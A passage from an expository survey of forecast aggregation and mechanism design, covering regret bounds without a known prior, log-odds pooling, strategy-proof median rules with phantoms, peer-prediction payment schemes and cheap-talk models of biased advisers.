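If the sources' evidence is independent, an aggregator who knows the prior can combine their forecasts correctly without knowing how accurate the sources are. Without the prior, she can be badly wrong. For the three Tel Aviv forecasts of 77%, 60% and 90%, the correct combined forecast is 99.9% if the prior probability of rain was 20%, and 98% if it was 50%. If the prior was 90%, the correct forecast is only 36%, because the services that forecast 77% and 60% must have seen signs of dry weather to go below the prior.

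Arieli and colleagues construct a pair of worlds to show how much regret this ignorance makes unavoidable with two sources. In the dry world, the prior probability of rain is 19%, and each source either learns for certain that it will stay dry or reports 1/2. In the wet world, the prior is 81%, and each source either learns for certain that it will rain or reports 1/2. When both sources report 1/2, their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 81% in the dry world, since both have moved up from 19%, and 19% in the wet world, since both have moved down from 81%. An aggregator who can't tell the worlds apart does best to answer 1/2, which is off by 0.309 either way. Both sources report 1/2 with probability 0.236, so her regret is $0.236\times0.309^2\approx0.0225$. The exact value is $(5\sqrt5-11)/8$, and no rule for two independent sources can guarantee less.

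Researchers have since come very close to this bound. Arieli and colleagues' own rule uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior and puts it into the formula, which gives a regret of 0.0260. A small adjustment to the guess lowers that to 0.0250. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) reached 0.0226 with a rule that a computer has to construct numerically. Chen and colleagues, in their work on prior-agnostic aggregation, match this with a rule that fits on one line:

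$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\left(\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\cdot\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This rule, called *log-odds pooling*, adds the logarithms of the reported odds and multiplies the sum by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ would be correct for an even prior, and $\alpha=1/2$ averages the log-odds. The safest value is 0.517, only slightly above the $1/2$ that gives an average. Chen and colleagues found its worst-case regret, 0.022599, by numerical search.

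This caution makes the safest rule less accurate in easy cases. If the prior is even and two independent sources both report 80%, the right answer is 94%, but the rule gives 81%. When each source is right 80% of the time, the rule's regret is about 0.012, more than half of its worst-case regret.

Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is strictly harder when the aggregator also does not know the state values, which are how often each weather pattern brings rain. They again use two indistinguishable worlds. In world A the chance of rain is either 0 or 5/6, and in world B it is either 1/6 or 1. The sources report 1/6 or 5/6 in both. When they disagree, the higher report must be right in world A, because only the rainier pattern can produce it, while the lower report must be right in world B.

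| Rule for two independent sources | Regret, states known | Regret, state values unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average of forecasts as prior | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| The same with adjusted guess | 0.0250 | 0.0303 |
| Log-odds pooling, best $\alpha$ | 0.0226 | 0.0255 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

The best $\alpha$ rises to 0.585 when the state values are unknown.

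Someone who has an archive of a source's forecasts may not need these rules. Honest forecasts average to the prior, so the archive reveals the prior even without a record of outcomes. Knowing the prior reduces regret to zero when the states are known and conditions have not changed. Chen and colleagues show that when the state values are unknown, some regret is unavoidable even with the prior, and that a version of log-odds pooling reduces it to 0.0228, against a lower bound of 0.0225.

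More independent sources make the problem worse, which sounds wrong until one remembers that they help the ideal aggregator too. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd put the probability of yes at 75%, and the rest put it at 25%. Arieli and colleagues describe two worlds that can produce this crowd. If the prior was 50%, it appears when the answer is yes. If the prior was 70%, it appears when the answer is no, since a yes would have led 96% of the crowd to say 75%. One can add a third world in which a no looks like the second world's yes, then a fourth, and so on, until almost every crowd is ambiguous. With $n$ sources the regret of any rule is at least

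$$\frac14-3\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

This bound is vacuous for fewer than about a thousand sources, but it is 0.16 for ten thousand and 0.24 for a million. In the worst case, a million honest and independent forecasts are almost useless to someone who does not know the prior.

### When one source knows everything the other knows

Two doctors may have read the same file, but only one has seen a further test. The ideal aggregator follows the better-informed doctor, while the real one lacks the information to identify that doctor.

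Averaging the two doctors' forecasts has a regret of 1/16, because one doctor may know the answer while the other knows nothing. Following the more confident doctor can be worse, with a regret of at least 0.071. For example, one doctor may say 20%, while the other, who has the same information plus an extra test, says 70%. The rule then follows the first doctor, whose forecast is further from 50%, even though the second has more information.

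The best rule that Arieli and colleagues found lies between the two. It weights each forecast $x$ by its precision, $1/(x(1-x))$, or by the square root of the precision if the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. Forecasts of 60% and 90% give 82%, compared with an average of 75%. The regret is exactly $(5\sqrt5-11)/8$, the same number as before, and no rule can do better. Chen and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the state values are unknown. With a long archive of forecasts, the aggregator could identify the better-informed doctor and have no regret.

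### Known accuracy, unknown overlap

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) considers the case where the accuracy of each source is known but the correlation between sources is not. It looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, rather than the lowest regret.

In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. One study found that 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients cough. Another found that 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together. Treating everyone who coughs yields $\tfrac12(0.9\times30-0.5\times20)=8.5$ on average, whatever the correlation between the symptoms. Treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5.

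No strategy that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. To see why, suppose every patient has at least one of the symptoms.

| Symptoms | Covid patients | Flu patients | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 50% | 10% | Treat |
| Both | 40% | 40% | Treat |
| Fever only | 10% | 50% | Do not treat |

Even a doctor who knew this whole table would treat exactly the patients who cough, so fever adds nothing to the decision. If she assumed the symptoms were independent, she would also treat patients with neither symptom. That would raise the average payoff to 8.75 if the symptoms were in fact independent, but could lower it to 7.5 if they were not.

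De Oliveira and colleagues prove that relying on the best single source is always optimal in this sense when there are two states and two possible actions. With more actions, using several sources can be better. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, the best plan bases the first treatment on cough and the second on fever, and guarantees 17, while using one symptom alone would guarantee 15. With two states and $m$ actions, at most $m-1$ sources are needed, however many are available, so someone choosing among the 101 whole percentages might need 100 sources.

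With two states, a worst-case strategy can also safely follow a unanimous recommendation. This can be a mistake when the sources are known to be independent. If rain was 20% likely and two independent sources now each put it at 45%, the combined probability is 73%. Someone who carries an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not should take it, even though both sources would have advised against it.

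De Oliveira and colleagues report that Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) proved that if all the sources are equally good, following one at random is optimal for worst-case payoff and for regret. This agrees with Guo and Kong's result that, without attackers, averaging equally accurate sources guarantees no more than picking one.

All of these results allow for the worst possible correlation. Levy and Razin (2022) instead let the decision-maker put a bound on it. For example, the decision-maker might assume that, in each state, correlation makes the observed combination of reports at most 1.5 times more or less likely than it would be under independence. The odds calculated by assuming independence can then be wrong by a factor of at most $1.5^2=2.25$. If two sources are each right 80% of the time and both say yes, the odds of 16 to 1 become a range from about 7 to 1 to 36 to 1, or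 a probability of 88% to 97%. The bound is hard to choose. If one source copies the other, two false yeses are five times as likely as under independence, so a bound of 1.5 rules out copying.

### Averaging when evidence has diminishing returns

An intermediate assumption, between full independence and no restriction, is that each new piece of evidence adds less than the one before. This excludes the lamp example, where the first switch is worthless by itself but adding the second determines the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies such evidence for numerical forecasts, for example of economic growth. It measures a rule by the share of the possible improvement it achieves, where 0 means doing no better than the prior and 1 means using all the sources' evidence perfectly.

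With $k$ sources and diminishing returns, following one at random achieves a share of at least $1/k$, and no method guarantees more. Suppose a number $r$ is drawn uniformly from 1 to $k$, and the answer is then encrypted so that any $r$ sources together determine it but any $r-1$ reveal nothing about it. On average each further source adds the same amount, so the diminishing-returns assumption holds. But every source reports the prior unless $r=1$, which has probability $1/k$.

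Neyman and Roughgarden therefore propose a stronger condition, *projective substitutes*. For any two groups of sources, the first group's prediction of what the second believes must not get worse on average when both groups learn one more source's evidence. Under this condition, either the forecasts differ a good deal and averaging cancels some of their errors, or each forecast is already fairly good.

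| Number of sources | Random source | Average | Limit for any rule without the prior | Average pushed away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

So plain averaging is nearly optimal without the prior. The last column shows what the prior adds. Suppose growth is usually 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for an average of 1.3%. Each model probably lacks some of the others' evidence, so the average is too close to 3%, and the aggregator should move it further away. For large panels, the recommended factor for multiplying the average's distance from 3% approaches $\sqrt3$, which would turn 1.3% into about 0.1%.

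The guarantees are still modest. For ten sources, averaging is sure to achieve only 18% of the possible improvement.

### Asking sources about each other

Sources' forecasts sometimes leave out information that an aggregator needs. Babichenko and Garber give an example with three independent clues, each right 75% of the time, and an even prior. The first source sees clues 1 and 2, and the second sees clues 2 and 3. Both sources report 50% whether the clues are no-yes-no or yes-no-yes, but the three clues together justify 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. Even an aggregator who knew the whole set-up could not tell these cases apart, so no number of past outcomes would help her. Babichenko and Garber prove that she can learn the ideal rule from outcomes if the sources' forecasts together determine every clue. If the quality of the clues changes over time, she also needs to know the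 prior.

The aggregator can solve the example by also asking the first source what she expects the second to report. She expects an average report of 70% if the shared clue is yes and 30% if it is no. This works because the sources know how their evidence overlaps, even though the aggregator does not.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, uses the same kind of knowledge. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. It can distinguish the two worlds above that produced the same crowd, if people answer yes whenever they think yes is more likely than no.

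| | Prior 50%, truth is yes | Prior 70%, truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 75% | 75% |
| Average prediction of that share | 56% | 88% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

Suppose people answer yes more often when yes is true. Nobody is certain of the truth, so everyone predicts something between the share of yeses expected if yes is true and the lower share expected if it is false. The actual share is at the top of that range if yes is true and at the bottom if it is false, so it exceeds the average prediction only when yes is true.

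This argument needs a large crowd whose members have independent evidence and know how common each answer would be in either case. If everyone copied the same newspaper and knew it, they would all give the same answer and predict that everyone else would too, so no answer would be more common than predicted. The rule is also easier to attack than a majority vote. In the first column of the table, dishonest people could reverse the rule's result by answering no and predicting that everybody else will say yes. They would need to make up only 16% of the crowd, compared with a third to reverse the vote. Payment schemes such as Prelec's Bayesian truth serum can reward honest answers, but they only motivate people who care about the payment.

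In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) study how much an aggregator can learn by asking sources additional questions. In their leading example, a quantity is the sum of many independent parts of equal variance. Each source knows one private part, and all of them know one common part. With 100 sources, the best combination of their forecasts removes only 4% of the variance, because every report includes the common part and the aggregator cannot separate it. But if she asks one source to predict another's report, the answer is exactly the common part. She can then subtract it from every report, add up the private parts, and add the common part once to get the total with no error.

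More generally, suppose every group of sources may share some independent evidence of its own. Frongillo and colleagues prove that $n$ questions to $n$ sources are enough to recover everything. The aggregator in effect asks each source in turn what her evidence adds to that of the sources before her. With only $d$ questions, the aggregator can guarantee removing at most a share $d/n$ of the variance.

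The later questions are hard to answer because each requires a source to reason about what earlier sources would have said. Frongillo and colleagues therefore also limit how many layers of such reasoning a question may involve, as when a source is asked what A expects B to expect C to report. For 100 sources, their bounds imply that forecasts alone leave up to 96% of the variance unexplained, and that adding questions about what one other source will say reduces this only to 85%. Ten layers would reduce it to 7%, but nobody can reliably answer questions with that many layers. The method would also require about 19 trillion questions, one for every group of up to ten sources.

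The scheme relies on payments to keep sources honest, scoring each answer against the outcome or against other sources' answers. Telling the truth is then the only equilibrium, provided that the sources care only about the payments and know the joint distribution of everyone's evidence. A single source who breaks these assumptions can badly distort the estimate. In the example with 100 sources, the aggregator's estimate is the sum of all reports minus 99 times the answer to the extra question, so a lie of 1 in that answer shifts the estimate by 99, while the quantity itself typically varies by only about 10. Since every source knows the common part, the aggregator could ask all of them the extra question and use the median answer, which would be correct as long as most of them were honest.

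## Rules and payments that make honest reporting pay

A designer who faces strategic sources can either choose a rule under which misreporting does not help them or pay them for honest answers. Under Dietrich and List's definition, a source has an opportunity to manipulate the result on a question if an honest report would leave the result different from her own view, and some other report would move it towards her view with everyone else's reports unchanged. A rule is non-manipulable if no source ever has this opportunity.

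In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, its employment and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

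When the panel averages reports on productivity alone, an expert can shift the result by exaggerating, as with the ministry's growth forecast. Expert 3 can report 115 instead of 106, which raises the average from 103 to 106. If the panel uses the median, she already has the result she wants. Expert 1 would like a higher result, but any report above 106 leaves the median at 106, and a report below 106 could only lower it. Expert 2 would like a lower result, but can only leave the median unchanged or raise it.

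Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study what happens when everyone manipulates an average. A group invests its common wealth according to the average of its members' reported probabilities for an event. Each member wants the group to prosper and knows what the others believe, but trusts only their own belief. In equilibrium, the average report equals the median of the combined list of the $n$ true beliefs and the $n-1$ numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$.

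For example, suppose the three Tel Aviv forecasters play this game, and their beliefs about the chance of rain are 60%, 77% and 90%. The first reports 0% and the other two report 100%. The average is 67%, which is the median of 33%, 60%, 67%, 77% and 90%. The forecasters seem to disagree sharply in their reports, although all three think rain is more likely than not.

### Medians with fixed votes

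The extra numbers in that median are known as *phantoms*, because they act like the votes of people who do not exist. They come from a theorem that Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved about voting. In the modern form that Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, give, it concerns rules with three properties:

- *Anonymity*: it does not matter who made which report.
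- *Efficiency*: the rule never picks a result if everyone prefers some other one.
- *Strategy-proofness*: no source can get a result she prefers by misreporting.

A rule has all three properties if and only if it can be written as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\operatorname{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the reports and the designer fixes the phantoms $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}$ in advance. Phantoms do not spoil honesty because the argument for the median never depended on where the other reports came from. With three sources there are two phantoms, and their position makes a large difference.

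| Position of the two phantoms | Result |
|---|---|
| One at each end of the scale | The median report |
| Both at the bottom | The lowest report |
| Both at the top | The highest report |
| Both at 3% | 3%, unless all reports are on the same side of it; then the report closest to 3% |

The first three rows are *quantile rules*, which always pick the report at a fixed place in the order. Dietrich and List note that a quantile other than the median can be more accurate if sources are known to lean one way. For example, if experts usually overestimate, the designer can pick a report from the lower part of the order without giving anyone a reason to lie. If efficiency is not required, there can be $n+1$ phantoms, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). This allows rules that ignore the reports, such as always answering 3%, which are impossible to manipulate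 but useless for learning from the sources.

Moulin's theorem assumes *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each source has one favourite result and, of two results on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. The assumption is natural for a source who wants the panel to adopt her own estimate, but it fails for a trader who has bet that the official growth forecast will be far from 3% in either direction.

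Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, independently in 1975, proved that letting one fixed voter decide is the only strategy-proof rule when at least three outcomes are possible, voters may rank them in any order and chance plays no role. Under plurality voting, for example, someone whose favourite candidate is certain to come third does better to vote for whichever of the other two she prefers. Moulin presented his result as a way around this theorem. Single-peaked preferences rule out many rankings, since nobody can prefer both a low and a high figure to everything between them.

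The median also has a justification that doesn't involve incentives. Nakada and Yoshimura show that it is the only efficient rule that meets two requirements. First, the result must never lose a majority vote to an alternative the rule rejected, whatever voters think about options other than their favourites. Second, changes to the most extreme reports must not affect the result. A weaker version of the first requirement, with some further conditions, leads to rules based on quantiles.

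These results do not guarantee that the median is accurate. In Moulin's theorem, an "honest" source reports the result she wants, which may not be what she believes. A lobbyist who believes growth will be 2% but wants the official forecast to be as high as possible has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at the top of the scale, and will report the top of the scale. This is not manipulation under Dietrich and List's definition either, because if reporting the top instead of 2% changes the median, it moves the median further from her belief.

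Suppose 20 of 100 sources are such lobbyists, and the estimates of the other 80 are normally distributed. The median of all 100 reports is then at about the 62nd percentile of the honest reports, about a third of a standard deviation too high. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* notes that strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences also resist manipulation by groups. This only means that a group can't gain by misreporting what its members want, and the lobbyists gain without misreporting what they want.

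Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, calculate how much accuracy a designer loses by using the median to estimate the average of a population's views. If the views have a normal distribution, the median's mean squared error is about $\pi/2$ times that of the average, so a designer using the median needs about 157 sources to match the accuracy of averaging 100 honest reports. This loss is modest, given that the median removes the sources' reason to exaggerate.

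The median can be much further from the average when views are lopsided. If views lie between 0 and 1, and slightly more than half of the sources are at 0 while the rest are at 1, the average is about 0.5 but the median is 0, a squared error of about 1/4. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the best strategy-proof rules have a worst-case squared error of 1/16 when there are many sources, and that evenly spaced phantoms achieve this. The same phantoms appear when everyone manipulates a plain average, so a designer who fears lopsided views may do better with a manipulated average than with the median of honest reports. Adding the phantoms directly works equally well, and the sources then don't need to guess what the others believe.

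### Several linked questions

The three experts' estimates also show that combining answers to each question separately can give inconsistent results, which cannot happen with a single question. Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of her other two estimates, but this does not hold for the medians. The median estimates of 106 thousand euros and 26 million workers multiply to 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, with a product of 3,090 billion and an average GDP estimate of 3,016 billion.

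An obvious repair is to calculate GDP by multiplying the medians for productivity and employment. The result is consistent, but Expert 1 can now manipulate it. She believes GDP will be 2,900 billion, and the panel's figure is 2,756 billion. If she reports employment of 27.4 million instead of 25 million, the median for employment rises to 27.4 million and GDP to about 2,900 billion. The panel's employment figure is then further from what she believes, but if only GDP matters for the decision, she may not care.

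Dietrich and List prove that this problem is general. A rule that accepts every consistent set of reports can be non-manipulable only if it meets two conditions. First, the result on each question must depend only on the reports about that question. The repair violates this condition. Second, if a source changes her report to match the current result, the result must not change. The average violates this one. Average productivity is 103, but if Expert 2 raised her report from 87 to 103, the average would rise to 108.3. An expert who believed 103 could therefore report 87 and get the result she wanted.

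These conditions clash with consistency whenever at least three questions are linked so that some answers conflict as a set although any smaller selection of them would be possible. For such problems, Dietrich and List prove that no non-manipulable rule can

- accept every consistent set of reports,
- always give consistent results,
- treat sources alike, and
- be neutral when the panel splits between two complete sets of answers, so that if the two camps exchanged views, the result would switch too.

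A yes-or-no example shows where the conflict comes from. Three experts are asked whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. One says yes to all three, another only to the first, and another only to the second. Majorities say yes to the first two questions but no to the third, even though yes to the first two implies yes to the third. A rule that handles each question separately and treats all experts alike and both answers alike can do little except follow these majorities.

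Probability reports are no easier to protect from manipulation. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) prove that when a panel assigns probabilities to more than a single proposition and its negation, any non-manipulable rule for combining them must either have a dictator or sometimes overrule a unanimous panel. The result holds because a non-manipulable rule must handle each proposition separately. By an older theorem, the only rules that do this, respect unanimity and always give coherent probabilities are weighted averages. But any source with some weight can shift a weighted average by exaggerating, unless one source has all the weight.

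The median works for rain and no rain because the two medians add up to 1, but with three outcomes the medians may not. For example, if three forecasters predict whether interest rates will rise, stay the same or fall, and their probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each outcome is 0.3 and the total is only 0.9.

This problem has partial solutions. If the experts' estimates fall in the same order on every question, the medians are always consistent, because they all come from the middle expert. That isn't true in the GDP example, where Expert 2 has the lowest productivity estimate and the highest employment estimate. The repair described above protects productivity and employment from manipulation, leaving only GDP exposed. But the choice of which questions to protect affects the answers. If the panel took medians for productivity and GDP and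 calculated employment from them, it would get 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million.

Expert 1 also may not use an opportunity to manipulate. To do so, she has to know roughly what the others will report, work out how to exploit it, and be willing to mislead her colleagues. A secret simultaneous ballot makes it harder for her to know what the others will report.

### Payments when nobody learns the truth

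Sources who don't care about the result may still need a reason to report carefully. A proper scoring rule can provide one if the truth eventually comes out, but there is no official record of whether a restaurant meal was good. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed scoring each report against another person's report instead, which they called *peer prediction*. The following example applies their numbers to restaurants.

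1. The operator of a review site knows that half of all restaurants are good, that 85% of diners at a good restaurant enjoy their meal, and that 45% do at a poor one.
2. Each diner reports a good or a bad meal.
3. The operator pairs each diner with another from the same restaurant, and uses the first diner's report to calculate the probability that the partner will report a good meal. By Bayes' rule this is 71% if the first diner reports a good meal and 54% if she reports a bad one.
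4. The operator pays the first diner according to how well this probability predicted the partner's actual report.

Suppose the payment in dollars is 2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the partner's report. This is a proper scoring rule. The last two columns apply if the partner is honest.

| First diner reports | Payment if partner reports good | Payment if partner reports bad | Expected payment after a good meal | Expected payment after a bad meal |
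|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.66 | 0.76 | **1.40** | 1.24 |
| Bad | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.33 | **1.31** |

Honest reporting earns the most in both cases. Paying people just to agree would not achieve this, because a diner who had a bad meal still thinks her partner probably had a good one. Peer prediction avoids the problem by giving a larger reward for agreeing on the less expected answer, relative to what the other report would have earned.

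The main objection is that diners can earn more by always reporting a good meal, which doesn't even require them to remember the food. In the same table, each diner gets $1.66 if everyone does this, while honest diners get $1.37 on average. This is also an equilibrium, because a diner who alone reported a bad meal would get only $1.38.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, prove that for yes-or-no reports, a carefully chosen scoring rule and a small change to the method can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. In the restaurant example, such a change could be to deduct $1 from a diner's payment whenever all the other diners agree. The diner can't affect whether the others agree, so her best report stays the same. Twenty honest diners would all agree only about 2% of the time, so the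 deduction would rarely apply. If everyone always reports a good meal, it always applies, and the payment falls to $0.66.

Their proof requires one answer to be more common than the other, because otherwise nothing distinguishes honest people from people who all report the opposite of what they saw. It also does not show whether real people will find the best equilibrium. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which participants were honest more often when paid a flat fee than when paid by peer prediction. This was a hard test for the method, because the task took little effort and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. Still, a complicated payment rule may prompt people to look for tricks they would not otherwise have considered.

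Peer prediction also requires the operator to know the statistics in step 1. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of the others' answers, as the surprisingly popular rule does. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

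With the numbers above and a large crowd at one restaurant, a diner who had a bad meal expects to score 0.15 for saying so and −0.19 for hiding it, even though she thinks any other diner is 54% likely to have had a good one. Honesty scores higher because her own bad meal is evidence that bad meals are more common here than others will predict. Kong and colleagues point out that the theory requires infinitely many respondents even for honesty to be an equilibrium.

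If the same people answer many similar questions, there is a simpler way to pay them without prior statistics. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying two raters for agreeing on the same question and subtracting the rate at which their answers agree on different questions. Honest diners with the statistics above agree 62.5% of the time about the same restaurant and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08 per question. Diners who always report a good meal agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. *Correlated agreement* extends this to questions with more than two possible answers by counting any two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

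This scheme discourages lazy answers but not every kind of collusion. Diners who all swap good and bad earn as much as honest ones. A group could earn much more by reporting a good meal whenever the restaurant's name begins with a letter from A to M. If half of the names do, its members would always agree about the same restaurant and half the time about different ones, which earns 0.5 instead of 0.08. The payment rewards any information that the raters share, including information that may be clearer and easier to observe than the quality of the food. Proofs that honesty pays best typically rule this out by assuming that a rater's answer depends only on her own impression.

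Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, make that assumption about self-interested sources, but add adversaries who may collude and report anything. Adversaries do direct damage with their false reports, and they can also distort the payments so that lying becomes profitable for everyone else. The proposed remedy is to pay each self-interested source for the *mutual information* between her answers and the others' answers, here measured as

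$$\tfrac12\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\bigr|,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is how often she answers $x$ while the others' answer is $y$. For two honest diners this is again 0.08. It is zero if her answers have nothing to do with theirs, and she can't increase it by distorting what she saw. The operator estimates it with a learning method that tolerates corrupted data.

With enough questions and sources, honest reporting then pays almost as much as the best possible strategy, and strictly more than answering without looking, whatever the adversaries do. But this protection depends on the learning method. With Qiao and Valiant's algorithm for corrupted batches, the guarantee holds only if at most one in 900 sources is an adversary. Later algorithms that tolerate far more corruption might raise this limit.

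Many systems use a cruder payment that rewards whoever sides with the majority. Some blockchain oracles, services that supply outside facts to programs on a blockchain, work this way. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, analyse a version for yes-or-no questions in which the majority shares a reward and the minority shares a penalty. The designer can adjust the ratio of reward to penalty. Each source either investigates and reports what she finds, or skips the investigation and gives the answer that seemed more likely beforehand.

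A larger reward does not always help. In one case, five of eleven sources skip the work and all answer no, while the other six are each right 55% of the time. The five share the reward if at least one of the six also says no, which happens 98% of the time. Raising the reward makes skipping the work more attractive, lowering it makes doing the work unprofitable, and no ratio avoids both problems. In another case, four of ten sources skip the work and signals are right 90% of the time. A default ratio fails there, but a better one succeeds.

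Chen and Golab assume that most sources do the work and that nobody colludes, so their result does not answer the main objection to peer prediction, which is that sources who all skip the work always agree and still share the reward.

The payments also have to outweigh anything a source could gain elsewhere by lying. In the restaurant example, an honest report of a bad meal is worth only 7 cents more than a false report of a good one. If the owner offers $20 for a good review, the operator would have to multiply all the payments by about 290 to make honesty worthwhile, and the highest and lowest payments for a single review would then differ by about $260.

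## Equilibrium models of advisers with a stake in the decision

A payment scheme or a non-manipulable rule works only if the decision-maker sticks to it after hearing the reports. Many decision-makers can't promise that. After hearing her engineers, a minister will do whatever seems best to her, and the engineers choose what to say with this in mind. Economists study such situations by looking for an *equilibrium*, in which each side does as well as it can given how the other behaves, and the listener draws correct conclusions from what she hears.

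### One biased adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a single adviser who knows the facts and can say anything without penalty. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on flood defences, and the right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million euros. An engineer knows the right amount but always wants to spend 10 million more. Each of them suffers a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they want.

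The engineer cannot convey an exact figure, because he would add 10 million if the minister believed him, 20 million if she subtracted 10, and so on. But a vaguer message can be credible. Suppose he tells her only whether the right amount is below or above 30 million. She spends 15 million in the first case and 65 million in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the right amount is exactly 30, the engineer would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't care which message he sends. If the right amount is lower, he prefers 15, and if it is higher, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

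Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs an error in the proof, but the theorem stands. The closer the two sides' interests, the finer the ranges can be.

| Engineer's bias (million euros) | Most ranges possible | Minister's typical error (million euros) |
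|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1, so no information | 29 |

These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the engineer talks nonsense and the minister ignores him.

Both would gain if the minister could commit to spending whatever the engineer asked for. She would overspend by 10 million every time, which is better than a typical error of 18 million, and he would get exactly what he wants. But once he named a figure, she would know it was 10 million too high and want to cut it.

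### A second adviser who knows the same facts

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two advisers one after the other. They find that no equilibrium reveals everything the advisers know. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. A second engineer who also wants more spending has little reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. A treasury official who wants less spending would correct it, but he would also object to an honest figure, so the minister can't simply side with him. Krishna and Morgan also show that a longer debate, with a chance of rebuttal, can lead the advisers to reveal everything.

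Simultaneous reports seem to offer an easier solution when the advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose one engineer wants spending to be 10 million too high, another wants it to be 20 million too high, and the minister spends the lower of the figures they report. If one reports the right amount, the other can't raise spending by reporting more and would only hurt himself by reporting less, so both report the truth.

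Battaglini (1999), in an early version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objects that such equilibria depend on arbitrary beliefs, such as the minister's belief in the 40 when the two figures are 40 and 70 million. Suppose each engineer has the same tiny chance of misreading the data. If their figures differ, the minister concludes that one of them misread it, and since she can't tell which, her best choice is to spend 55. But an engineer who knows that the right amount is 40 can now report 60 and get 50, which is what he wants. Battaglini concludes that no fully revealing equilibrium about a single quantity survives small errors of this kind. The minister could threaten to choose something everybody dislikes whenever the reports disagree, but she would have no reason to carry out the threat.

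### Asking each adviser about the right thing

Most decisions involve more than one quantity. Battaglini (2002) proves that in such decisions, two advisers can usually reveal everything they know, however much their interests differ from the decision-maker's.

Suppose the minister must also set a budget for roads. The first adviser wants 10 million too much for both flood defences and roads, while the second wants 10 million too much for flood defences only. The first agrees with the minister about how to divide any given total, and the second agrees with her about roads once the amount for flood defences is fixed. So she asks the first adviser how much flood defences need, asks the second what the total should be, and spends the remainder on roads.

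If the right amounts are 40 for flood defences and 60 for roads, honest reports of 40 for flood defences and 100 for the total produce those amounts, and neither adviser gains by lying. The first adviser prefers 50 and 70, so the squared distance from his ideal is $10^2+10^2=200$. If he reports 45 for flood defences, the result is 45 and 55, and the distance rises to $5^2+15^2=250$. The second adviser prefers 50 and 60, a squared distance of 100. If he reports a total of 105, all the extra money goes to roads, and the distance rises to 125.

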